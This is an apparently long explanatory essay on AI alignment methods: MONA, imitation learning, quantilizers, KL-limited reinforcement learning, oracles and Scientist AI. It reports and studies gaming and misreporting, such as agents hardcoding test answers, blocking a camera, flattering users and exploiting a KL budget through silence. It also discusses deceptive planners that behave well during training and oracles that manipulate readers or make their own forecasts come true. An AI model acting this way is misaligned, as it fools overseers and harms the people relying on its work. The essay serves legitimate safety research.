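Filan, who follows computer Go, thought Move 37 was a poor example. Lee took a long time to reply, and commentators found the move unusual but not foolish, so a top professional might have approved of it. Filan thought openings discovered by Go programs were better examples, because their purpose may become clear only about ten moves later. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur-level program to see how far the trained program could surpass its overseer.

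A MONA agent could surpass its overseer to some extent. Another theorem in the paper covers an overseer who forecasts how well a given expert would do after each possible action. An agent that always takes the action with the best forecast earns at least as much reward, on average, as the expert. Lindner expected a larger gain in practice because judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. For example, he often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would never have thought of it.

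Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the AI systems of early 2025 with MONA, because it would probably reduce performance and those systems could do only limited harm. They recommended improving monitoring first. They thought MONA might become necessary once developers could no longer reliably detect reward hacking or correct it in time. They also made an exception for a developer who can't tolerate even rare hidden violations of some safety rule and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can select for behaviour the monitor misses.

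### When a model gives the approval

The grid experiment used exact forecasts, which no real overseer could supply. Heath replaced them with learned ones. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a hack, then used the difference between their predictions as approval.

In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked but completed the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can rarely push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the hack, which requires blocking the camera and pushing in two. The run was also short, at 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that longer training might produce either a competent agent or a hacking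 one.

The classifiers also needed examples that somebody had already identified as hacks. Such examples are easy to identify in a grid where a hack means two boxes in the hole, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody recognises. Since the agent maximises the learned approval at every step, it can still exploit the approval model's errors within a step, as a chatbot does when training overoptimises a reward model.

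### What one step can still do

In the coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA doesn't prevent this, because it takes only one step. The researchers discouraged it by penalising long programs, with every 100 characters penalised as much as failing two of the ten tests. They could choose that penalty only because they had recognised the trick.

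A chatbot can also flatter a user in a single step. Lindner said that the usual training on human feedback is already a kind of MONA, since it typically rewards a chatbot for one reply at a time. MONA would therefore probably not have prevented the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update.

Developers can reduce the damage by making steps smaller. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that one small action has less effect on the world and offers fewer ways to fool the overseer. A commenter asked whether the agent would just learn to impress its judges. Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book", but could then approve going back. Shah also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click. This answer is sensible for clicks, which are easy to undo, but it helps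 less with a persuasive lie, which fits into one message and may also affect how the overseer judges the next step.

Lindner's rule is to choose the largest step within which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or start something people couldn't reverse. For a very capable agent, that step might be very small, and nobody knows how small.

MONA also does not protect against goals that an agent acquires in other ways, because the theorem describes what the training rewards, and an agent may end up wanting something else. Such an agent could take a single harmless-looking step that commits its later selves to its goal. An agent could also reach a multi-step hack by accident, if every step happened to look best to the overseer.

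Farquhar, Lindner and Shah expect single-step hacks to be fairly benign and mostly to produce useless behaviour, but research on how reward hacking spreads gives some reason to doubt this. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained models on real coding tasks. Models that learned to cheat on those tasks also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests. Later results are mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that researchers without access to Anthropic's models partly reproduced the finding, whereas the first post's own experiments produced reward hacking without severe misbehaviour elsewhere. If one-step cheating can spread like this, the hacks that MONA leaves in place could lead to worse behaviour than writing useless programs.

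### Errors the agent creates and errors it finds

In the coding experiment, the developer has no better measure of a program than the tests, so the developer really does approve of a program that passes them all. If the agent writes trivial tests one step earlier, its program gets more approval without being any better. The gap between approval and quality is overseer error that the agent caused, and MONA removes the reward for causing it.

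The loan experiment is harder to classify. If a careful person reading the summaries would have noticed the bias and objected, the monitor made a prediction error by letting the summaries through. If that person would also have missed the bias, the harm came from overseer error. MONA prevented the harm in either case, because the agent gained nothing in the first step by slanting a summary.

MONA does not correct errors that the overseer already makes. An assistant trained with it would get no later reward for persuading the woman by the river to compare insurance policies by price alone. But she already ignores the small print, and buying her the half-price policy takes only one step, so the assistant would still buy it.

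## Systems that imitate human decisions

An imitation learner estimates how likely a person is to take each possible action in a given situation, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a woman would renew her insurance policy 95% of the time and switch to a half-price one 5% of the time. An accurate imitator would also switch 5% of the time. An assistant that maximises her predicted approval would switch every time if it predicted that she would approve of switching more than renewing.

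Developers can train an imitator using only records of what people did. Training adjusts the system to give each recorded action a higher probability. Language models are first trained this way to predict the next word of human text, and developers then add training on rewards.

### The argument from human history

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that a good imitator of people almost certainly wouldn't wipe out humanity. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Since training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts extinction should justify every step of how it would happen.

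*AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025, but a draft had been public since at least April 2024, when Grilo (2024) shared it in a forum post of the same title. A commenter on the post agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. The commenter argued that nobody has ruled the world because nobody has been able to, so history provides little evidence about what people would do with that much power. Someone replied that people usually gain power gradually, that most lose interest in more wealth long before they could rule anyone, and that hardly anybody would want extinction.

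The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, and it matters more for some imitators than for others. Records of human behaviour are a good guide to how one imitator working at human speed would behave, but they don't show what a person would do with a million fast copies of themselves.

The argument also covers only extinction. A perfect imitation of a fraudster commits fraud.

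### Six arguments for danger

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator could be catastrophic. Their replies are most convincing where the training data contradicts the argument.

David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one and seize the world's resources to ensure success. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever pursued a goal that way, and that an advanced imitator would distinguish even very thorough human work from taking over the world. The reply is strong as long as the system samples from its predictions.

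Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that a text imitator might infer it was writing the story of a superintelligent AI, and continue the story by taking over. But a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so an accurate continuation wouldn't contain a plan that works. This is a strong argument against the risk of extinction but a weaker one against the risk of smaller harms, because many authors could write a convincing phishing email for a villain, and an imitator with access to an email account could send it.

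Three of the arguments concern a planner hidden inside the imitator. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions aims to predict accurately and might best do so by taking control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a component has only ever affected the computation around it. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it has no reason to plan effects on the outside world. Their reply depends on how much simpler that theory is than the more dangerous one, in which its choices do affect the outside world. A system that learns from text about computers already has much of the information needed to describe how programs affect the world, so the dangerous theory may not be much more complicated.

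Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan, and Cohen and Hutter restate the danger as a planning subroutine that decides to gain control over people. They reply that human planning is "a bit lazy", and that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. For example, the imitator might calculate which emails somebody would send to get computers built without sending any. This answers the worry about plans that stay inside the system, but not about plans that the system outputs.

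In 2019, Evan Hubinger and others described a planner that behaves well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goals. Cohen and Hutter say that training an imitator gives such a planner no reason to believe in a world that outlasts the current calculation. They also say that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that actually imitates people, which is so trivial that training should replace the planner with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the system's architecture and is harder to make when the planner and the imitating part share parameters. It is the weakest of their replies, although the 2019 paper said only that such deception might happen, and its examples were reinforcement learners.

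The remaining argument, which Christiano made in 2016, resembles his worry about a pseudo-genie that believes it is in a simulation. A careful predictor might consider the hypothesis that its data comes from intelligent beings who reproduce human behaviour but insert well-timed mistakes to gain influence over the real world. Those beings would have to choose our world from a range of worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter think it is simpler to suppose that the data comes directly from that range, without the beings. That is plausible, but it fails if the shortest description of the range is "whatever such beings would choose". Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

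### Predicting somebody who plans

A more ordinary danger requires no hidden goals. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reported her colleague Nate Soares's argument that simulating a human brain in physical detail would take far too much computing power. A practical predictor might instead work out what a person is trying to achieve and then use its own planning ability to reach the same goal. For instance, to predict how a mathematician will answer a hard question, it might have to split the problem into parts and solve each one. Taylor thought the need for such planning was clearer when predicting two weeks of human thought than when predicting a minute of it, which simple pattern recognition might handle.

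If such a predictor is better at planning than at inferring goals, it can produce a skilful plan for the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky feared a pseudo-genie would. Taylor thought a very accurate predictor would be safe but a somewhat accurate one might not be. This argument is better than the one about simulated planning, because here the imitator outputs the dangerous plan.

Others in the discussion were less worried. One expected machine learning to produce good approximate models of people without anybody understanding how planning works, much as a system can learn to predict the weather without built-in knowledge of it. Another suggested that if a predictor plans badly, a closely related one that plans better will make better predictions, so training will eventually select it. That works once the data contains examples on which the two predictors differ, but it doesn't help with a situation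 so rare that nobody has recorded what a person does in it. Taylor wasn't fully convinced by Soares's argument either.

### How small errors build up

An imitator can also fail without planning anything. Suppose one has learned from the engineer's records how to run the waterworks. In situations like those in the records, it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. One mistake may push the pressure to a level she never allowed. Since the records don't show what she would do at that level, the imitator may keep making mistakes until the run ends.

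If a bad step costs 1 and the run has *T* steps, a first mistake at step *t* can cost up to *T* − *t* + 1. The expected added cost is then at most

ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2 ≤ ε*T*².

For ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, ε*T*² is 10, out of a possible 100. An imitator that never recovered from a mistake would actually lose 4.9 on average, even though it would make no mistakes in about 90% of runs.

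*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The imitator runs the plant, preferably a simulated one, and the engineer records what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The imitator then trains on all the records so far, and the process repeats. As *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the expert is teaching the learner to recover from its past mistakes. Apart from a constant, the added cost is now at most about

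*u*ε*T*,

where *u* is the most that one mistake can cost if the engineer takes over straight afterwards. If *u* is 1, the example gives 0.1 instead of 10. But if a mistake is so bad that even she can't recover from it, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound goes back to ε*T*². Corrections therefore help most with mistakes that somebody can still undo.

The same problem can arise when developers add a safety layer to an imitator that has already been trained. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) studied a layer that replaces each unsafe action with a safe one, and tested it on records of real drivers. The imitation error grows in proportion to the length of the run if the layer is present during training, but can grow with the square of the length if developers add it only afterwards.

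These methods either require the engineer to review every situation or let the imitator act when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that asks the engineer for help when its data doesn't settle what she would do. It keeps a set of plausible models of her and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks her. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that she opens a valve and a 10% chance that she closes it, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator opens the valve 60% of the time, closes it 10% of the time, and asks her the remaining 30%.

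This method is more selective than Christiano's biased coin, and its requests become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite, even over infinitely many steps. For example, a probability of one over the square root of the number of steps would satisfy this and lead to about 2,000 questions in the first million decisions.

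### Human faults and human limits

A system that imitated the engineer perfectly would still repeat her mistakes. If she skips the water test when she is tired, the system would skip it too. It would also copy her good sense, including her reluctance to do things that nobody thought to forbid.

Developers can choose whom a system imitates, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that demonstrations have to come from experts, while non-experts can often give feedback. A perfect imitator is faster and more consistent than the expert it imitates, but otherwise no better. The paper therefore predicts that other methods will outperform imitation in the long run, but says imitators might still be useful as research assistants.

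An imitation of a human researcher could be very useful even if its only advantage were speed. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes building a faithful imitation and running it faster as computers improve. People could trust its work on AI safety for the same reasons they trusted the original researcher. The proposal depends on the imitation staying faithful over more working time than any researcher has ever recorded.

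Another way past the limit is to imitate a person who has help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a proposal in which a person answers questions while consulting a model, and the model trains to imitate the two working together. The person then consults the improved model, and the process repeats. With unlimited training, this approaches a huge tree of people consulting one another. The method works if people can always split a hard problem into easier ones, but not if some problems need an insight that no group can reproduce.

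*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a predictor about people who don't exist yet, since it might predict that some future researcher will know more than anyone alive. This approach still limits the system to what some conceivable human could do.

### Learning on the job

People also get better at their work, and Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that an imitator may not be able to copy that. His example is a model that watches a game-playing program learn Atari Breakout from scratch over a million rounds. The program improves by changing its own parameters, the numbers that determine how it plays, but the imitator's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The imitator may copy how the program plays at a particular stage, but Byrnes doesn't think it can reproduce the improvement that would have come next.

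By the same reasoning, a language model may be good at imitating Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an area of mathematics that appears in its training data. Byrnes doubts that it could imitate Joe spending years on a field nobody has invented yet, though he accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do so in principle.

Several commenters disagreed. One argued that a model can write notes to itself and build on them, which gives it many more steps of reasoning than it has when producing a single word. Byrnes replied that the model reads its notes with the same fixed parameters each time. He proposed a test in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then give it textbooks on the subject. He predicts the model would fail to make further progress, but he says nobody has run the experiment. Another commenter blamed the usual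 design of language models rather than imitation. Evidence from present-day agents can't settle the dispute on its own, because developers train them with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes language models as still "deployed as mostly static artifacts" and introduces a test for methods that let them absorb new information. If developers add such a method to an imitator, Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers the whole system unless the method imitates how people learn. The argument would not apply if the method rewarded the system for results.

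### Quantilizers

To get better results than plain imitation, developers can add a limited amount of selection. In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which scores the actions a person might take and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

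Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. If the person takes action *a* with probability D(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability Q(*a*), which is never more than D(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be a cost, never negative, that the score leaves out. Adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ D(*a*)*c*(*a*).

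So the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/*q* times the person's. With *q* = 0.01, the limit is 100 times, so if the person's actions have an average hidden harm of 0.02, the quantilizer's average can't exceed 2.

In the earlier example of the crater argument, one plan in 1,000 was a trap that scored above every safe plan. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks a trap 10% of the time, because traps make up a tenth of the top 1%. That figure stays the same however many plans there are, whereas a maximiser with 10,000 plans almost always picks a trap. The quantilizer's loss in score is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

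A 10% chance of disaster is far too high, so the right *q* depends on how often people cause disasters. If a person would cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000 decisions.

The cap applies to each choice separately, so a system that makes six choices in a row with *q* = 0.1 can be up to a million times as likely as the person to produce a particular sequence. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but developers then need a good estimate of how often people would follow each plan.

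Carey found that the guarantee holds when the score's errors are mostly left-out costs. If the score may be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

He also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximising agents in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Strict selection also leaves few demonstrations to learn from. One game had only 380, and the top 1% of those is about four.

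### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

A more common way to combine imitation with optimisation is a KL penalty or limit, which keeps a system's behaviour close to that of a starting model. In practice, the starting model is an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that staying close to such an imitation is less reassuring than staying close to a trustworthy person would be.

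Suppose the engineer would never switch off the pressure sensors, but her imitator assigns this a 1% probability because of uncertainty about what she would do. The imitator is still an excellent copy, since the other 99% goes to things she would do. A system that always switches off the sensors has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator, so a limit of 5 nats would allow it even though its divergence from the engineer is infinite.

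More data doesn't remove such doubts. An ideally careful imitator has to give some weight to the theory that the engineer behaves normally until some new kind of event, then does whatever earns the most reward. Her records can't refute this, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the theory gets a weight of roughly 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. A system can then act as the theory predicts while diverging from the imitator by a total of only about 20 ln 2, or 14 nats, however long it runs afterwards. As the records grow, simple events that have never happened become rarer, but so slowly that the safe limit on divergence hardly rises.

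This looks like Krueger's argument again, but it doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's reply to him. A pure imitator would act on the one-in-a-million theory about once in a million runs, whereas a system trained by reinforcement learning can learn to act on it more often because doing so earns more reward.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive the reply sounded. Its KL divergence from the imitator over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

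With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early on to establish a pattern of silence. Mixtral itself then predicted more silence, so the agent could continue using very little more of its budget. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, the agent managed the silent strategy only some of the time.

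A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the untrained teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make silence less frequent, and in the 20-nat case made it more frequent. The experiment shows how an agent can use a small budget once and change the rest of the conversation. It doesn't test the full theorem, since silence is simple for reasons other than earning a high reward, and Mixtral is weak by 2026 standards.

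Cohen and colleagues recommend using the imitator that asks for help as the starting model. If its set of plausible models includes a correct one, it never gives an action a higher probability than the engineer would, so anything she would never do gets zero probability and no KL budget allows it. They describe this as replacing "don't do anything I would never do", as far as the imitator knows, with "don't do anything I might never do". But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Training several models and taking their lowest prediction for each action might approximate it, although Cohen and colleagues wouldn't rely on that where a catastrophe is possible.

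*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes another design, an agent that plans for bad outcomes and consults a human mentor less and less. It should do at least about as well as the mentor. The paper gives only informal arguments and a toy case to support the hope that it would often do much better.

### Copied faults, wrong predictions and selection

A pure imitator can do harm by mispredicting the person or by accurately copying something the person shouldn't do. The second case corresponds to overseer error, except that the fault is in the person's actions rather than their approval. Neither harm results from optimising for approval, because the system doesn't choose actions for their approval scores.

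That changes when developers add selection. Suppose the woman by the river would accidentally buy a policy without flood cover once in 1,000 renewals, and her imitator predicts a chance of two in 1,000. Half of the imitator's bad purchases then copy her mistakes, and half are prediction errors. Now suppose a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 ranks the imitator's choices by predicted approval, and these cheap policies rank highest.

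| System | Buys a policy without flood cover |
|---|---|
| The woman herself, or a perfect imitator | 0.1% |
| Her imperfect imitator | 0.2% |
| Quantilizer using a perfect imitator | 10% |
| Quantilizer using the imperfect imitator | 20% |

Perfect prediction would halve the quantilizer's bad purchases, and removing the selection would prevent 99% of them. The remaining 10% with a perfect imitator is harm from optimisation working as intended, because the quantilizer correctly chose policies she would have approved.

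The silent teacher example involves both a flawed score and a flawed prediction. The designers rewarded pleasant-sounding replies when they wanted good teaching, and Mixtral probably assigned silence a much higher probability than it has among real teachers. A more accurate imitator would have increased the penalty for silence, but the agent would still have had a reason to stay silent.

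## Oracles: systems that only answer questions

An oracle only answers questions, so one might hope that it has no reason to steer anybody. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity recommender GiveWell, made an early case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). It criticised Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed MIRI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent.

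Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program gains nothing by tricking the driver. According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows people the result in a form they can understand. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most existing software, and Karnofsky expected the same to be true of artificial general intelligence.

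### Text as a way of acting

Yudkowsky replied that showing people the result is harder than it sounds. A chess program's full reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions. Nobody can read all of them, so the program needs a way to choose what to display. If it chooses an explanation by predicting how the user will respond, it is already selecting its output for its effect on a person.

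*Advanced nonagent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) makes a more general objection. If developers restrict an agent to writing text, writing becomes its way of acting. It still picks whichever message it expects to have the best consequences, and it treats its readers as part of the environment.

A real oracle would have to choose differently. Yudkowsky describes a "planning oracle" that looks for the plan that would work best if people carried it out, and ignores how likely they are to do so. If it advised a town on flood defences, for example, it would look for the defences that would work best if built, even if the town was unlikely to build them.

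| Message | Lives saved if the town follows it | Chance that the town follows it | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, stated plainly | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Plan B, stated plainly | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Plan A, with a false warning of a flood this week | 100 | 90% | 90 |

An agent limited to text sends the false warning because that message saves the most lives on average. A planning oracle scores each plan only by the lives it would save if the town followed it, so it recommends plan A and has no incentive to lie.

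### Asking which plan one would endorse

A planning oracle still needs a way to score plans. People who can't specify one may instead ask the oracle which plan they would endorse, and then carry out that plan.

Suppose the woman by the river asks an oracle which insurance policy she would be happiest to sign. An accurate oracle names the half-price policy, since she would give it a 10. She ends up without flood cover, just as she did with the assistant that maximised her approval, and the only difference is that she buys the policy herself.

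Leaving the last step to a person stops some bad plans. In *Tools versus agents*, a tool asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases, and anyone can see that the first should be rejected. But the woman won't reject the half-price policy, because it was chosen, as her question required, for looking good to her.

Asking about results instead of opinions may not help either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses an example from Christiano and others, in which a predictor forecasts what security cameras will show. A thief could steal a diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, and the footage would look the same as if the diamond were still there. Even if every prediction is accurate, people who always take the action whose predicted footage shows the most happy humans may get a world where people only look happy on camera.

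### A forecast that empties a bank

An oracle can also do harm when nobody asks it for a plan. Suppose a widely trusted oracle publishes a daily forecast of what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their savings. The bank has enough cash to pay 30% of them. If the forecast is below 30%, only the 4% who need money that day withdraw it. If the forecast is higher, everyone rushes to withdraw their savings before the cash runs out.

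| Published forecast | Depositors who withdraw | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 0 |
| 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Suppose an oracle publicly forecasts how many of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, and the depositors act on the forecast. "Almost none" and "almost all" would then both be accurate, but the bank survives only if the oracle gives the first answer. Scoring the oracle only on accuracy doesn't favor either answer.

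If withdrawals vary a little even without a run, predicting a run is more accurate than predicting calm. Suppose that without a run, 2% of depositors withdraw on half the days and 6% on the others. The best forecast that doesn't cause a run is still 4%, but it is now wrong by two points every day. A forecast of 100% is always exactly right because it causes everyone to withdraw. An oracle that maximises accuracy and takes its own influence into account would therefore predict the run.

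Rubi and Johannes give a similar example about the stock market in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. When a trusted oracle predicts that prices will rise or fall, people buy or sell accordingly, and prices move as predicted. Rubi and Johannes worry that a very capable oracle could go much further to make its forecasts come true. Ordinary life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under something else's control.

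Weaker versions of this already happen. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argue that a person's bad credit score can help cause the financial trouble it predicts. Lenders charge the person more, which makes insolvency more likely.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the answer will turn out false because people acted on it. An oracle rewarded for being right would lose reward whenever its warning prevented the harm.

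### Predicting a world that never reads the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a "counterfactual oracle" that gains nothing by influencing its readers. With a small probability, say 1%, the system hides the oracle's answer from everybody. An automatic judge later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The other 99% of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anybody reads the answer.

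Let *F* be the number in question and *o* the oracle's answer, and let *I* be 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. If the judge penalises the squared error, the reward is −*I*(*F* − *o*)², and its expected value is

−0.01 × E[(*F* − *o*)² | hidden].

Only hidden answers count toward the oracle's score, and a hidden answer can't change *F*. The oracle therefore does best by giving the average value of *F* in a world where nobody reads its answer, which is 4% for the bank.

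Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is a superintelligence that knows a message that would persuade people to release it. In their design, the oracle gets no reward for sending this message, because people read it only when no reward is available. This protects against an oracle whose goal is reward, but not against one that training has given some other goal.

They also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. A public prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but training did not reward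 the network for finding it.

Readers get an accurate forecast of a world slightly different from their own. The method is also slow. At one question a day and a 1% chance of hiding each answer, the oracle gets three or four scored answers a year. Scoring must be automatic and tamper-proof. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

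The method also depends on people not putting the same question to a second oracle when an answer disappears, though they will be tempted to. If the first oracle's prediction accounts for this, it describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and self-fulfilling forecasts become possible again.

Rubi and Johannes show that rival oracles have the same problem. Suppose two companies each publish a forecast for the bank, and depositors panic if either forecast is high. If each oracle expects the other to publish 100%, each is right to predict 100%, even if its own answer stays hidden. Two forecasts of 4% would be equally accurate.

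*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a later variant that hides the answer only in the imaginary world the oracle uses for its calculations, so people can read every real answer. But developers no longer collect hidden answers, which they used to check whether the oracle models that world correctly.

### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people believe are safe. In the most restricted version, it can only answer yes or no, which gives it little opportunity to persuade anyone.

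Combining such answers can make them dangerous again. Suppose people consider any five-bit message safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible ones. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each, but two harmless halves might form a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this method safe only if people can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they ask the second.

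A short list of possible answers doesn't prevent the bank run, because "almost all" could be on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the worst questions for this design are those where giving an answer can make it true. They recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

One proposed use of oracles is to find promising research projects. A funder could fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's comparison can be entirely subjective, in which case the oracle does best by naming whichever project the funder will later like most. It is then optimising for approval with a very small set of actions. The short list of options limits how the oracle can influence the funder, but does not improve the funder's judgement.

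### Asking a language model about the future

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor of what would appear in its training data. Given the opening of a document, the model uses it as evidence about what kind of world would contain that document, then predicts the rest. Someone could use this to get future research early, for example by prompting the model with the title page of an excellent AI safety paper from 2040.

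The danger is that the model may predict that another AI wrote the paper. Suppose it expects AI to write 20% of such papers in 2040, and that one human paper in 1,000 is as good as the prompt implies, compared with one AI paper in 20. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an AI author is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 93%.

Asking a predictive model for better work can make it more likely to predict that an AI wrote the text. If it also predicts that this AI is hostile, the most accurate continuation is what a hostile AI would write. This resembles Christiano's worry about a pseudo-genie that predicts a superintelligence will replace the engineer, except that here the prediction may be correct.

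The paper's main remedy is to write prompts that make a human author more likely. But a prompt can supply only observations, such as a name or a web address, which somebody could have faked. The model may also explain an observation in a way nobody intended. For instance, given the observation that Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he wanted to be near his family. If it also has evidence that he grew up there, it might instead infer that there was an earthquake.

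### What training leaves open

These designs assume that developers know what kind of predictor they have. Rubi and Johannes argue that training on historical records doesn't settle this, because the records contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecasts changed the outcome.

Suppose the bank's records come from years when nobody published forecasts. An oracle that ignores its own influence learns to predict 4%, and so does one that would exploit its influence if it had any. They make the same predictions on every past day, so we can't tell them apart by scoring them on those records. Their predictions differ only after people start reading the forecasts.

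The records also don't show whether the oracle is myopic or might give a worse forecast now to make a later question easier. There is some reason to expect myopia, because training penalizes forecasts that sacrifice accuracy. But it doesn't penalize a system that makes such sacrifices only after deployment. Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that many training methods produce myopic oracles by default, but they don't know how to make that outcome more likely.

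*Conditioning Predictive Models* is more hopeful. It argues that developers have a better chance of instilling accurate prediction than any other objective they know of, because it is so simple. But it accepts that knowing only that a model was trained on prediction is not enough to use it safely.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is leading an attempt to build an oracle that will keep to answering questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the system, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. The other uses these theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). In August, LawZero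 (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant towards the work.

Scientist AI is supposed to distinguish "somebody wrote that X" from "X is true". Suppose many customers praise a half-price insurance policy. A system that imitates text learns to praise it too. Scientist AI would treat each review as an event to explain. The policy might be good, or the reviewers might not have read the small print. It would separately estimate whether the policy covers floods. If this works, it could reduce overseer error, because people could ask it about the facts instead of asking it to predict their own uninformed approval.

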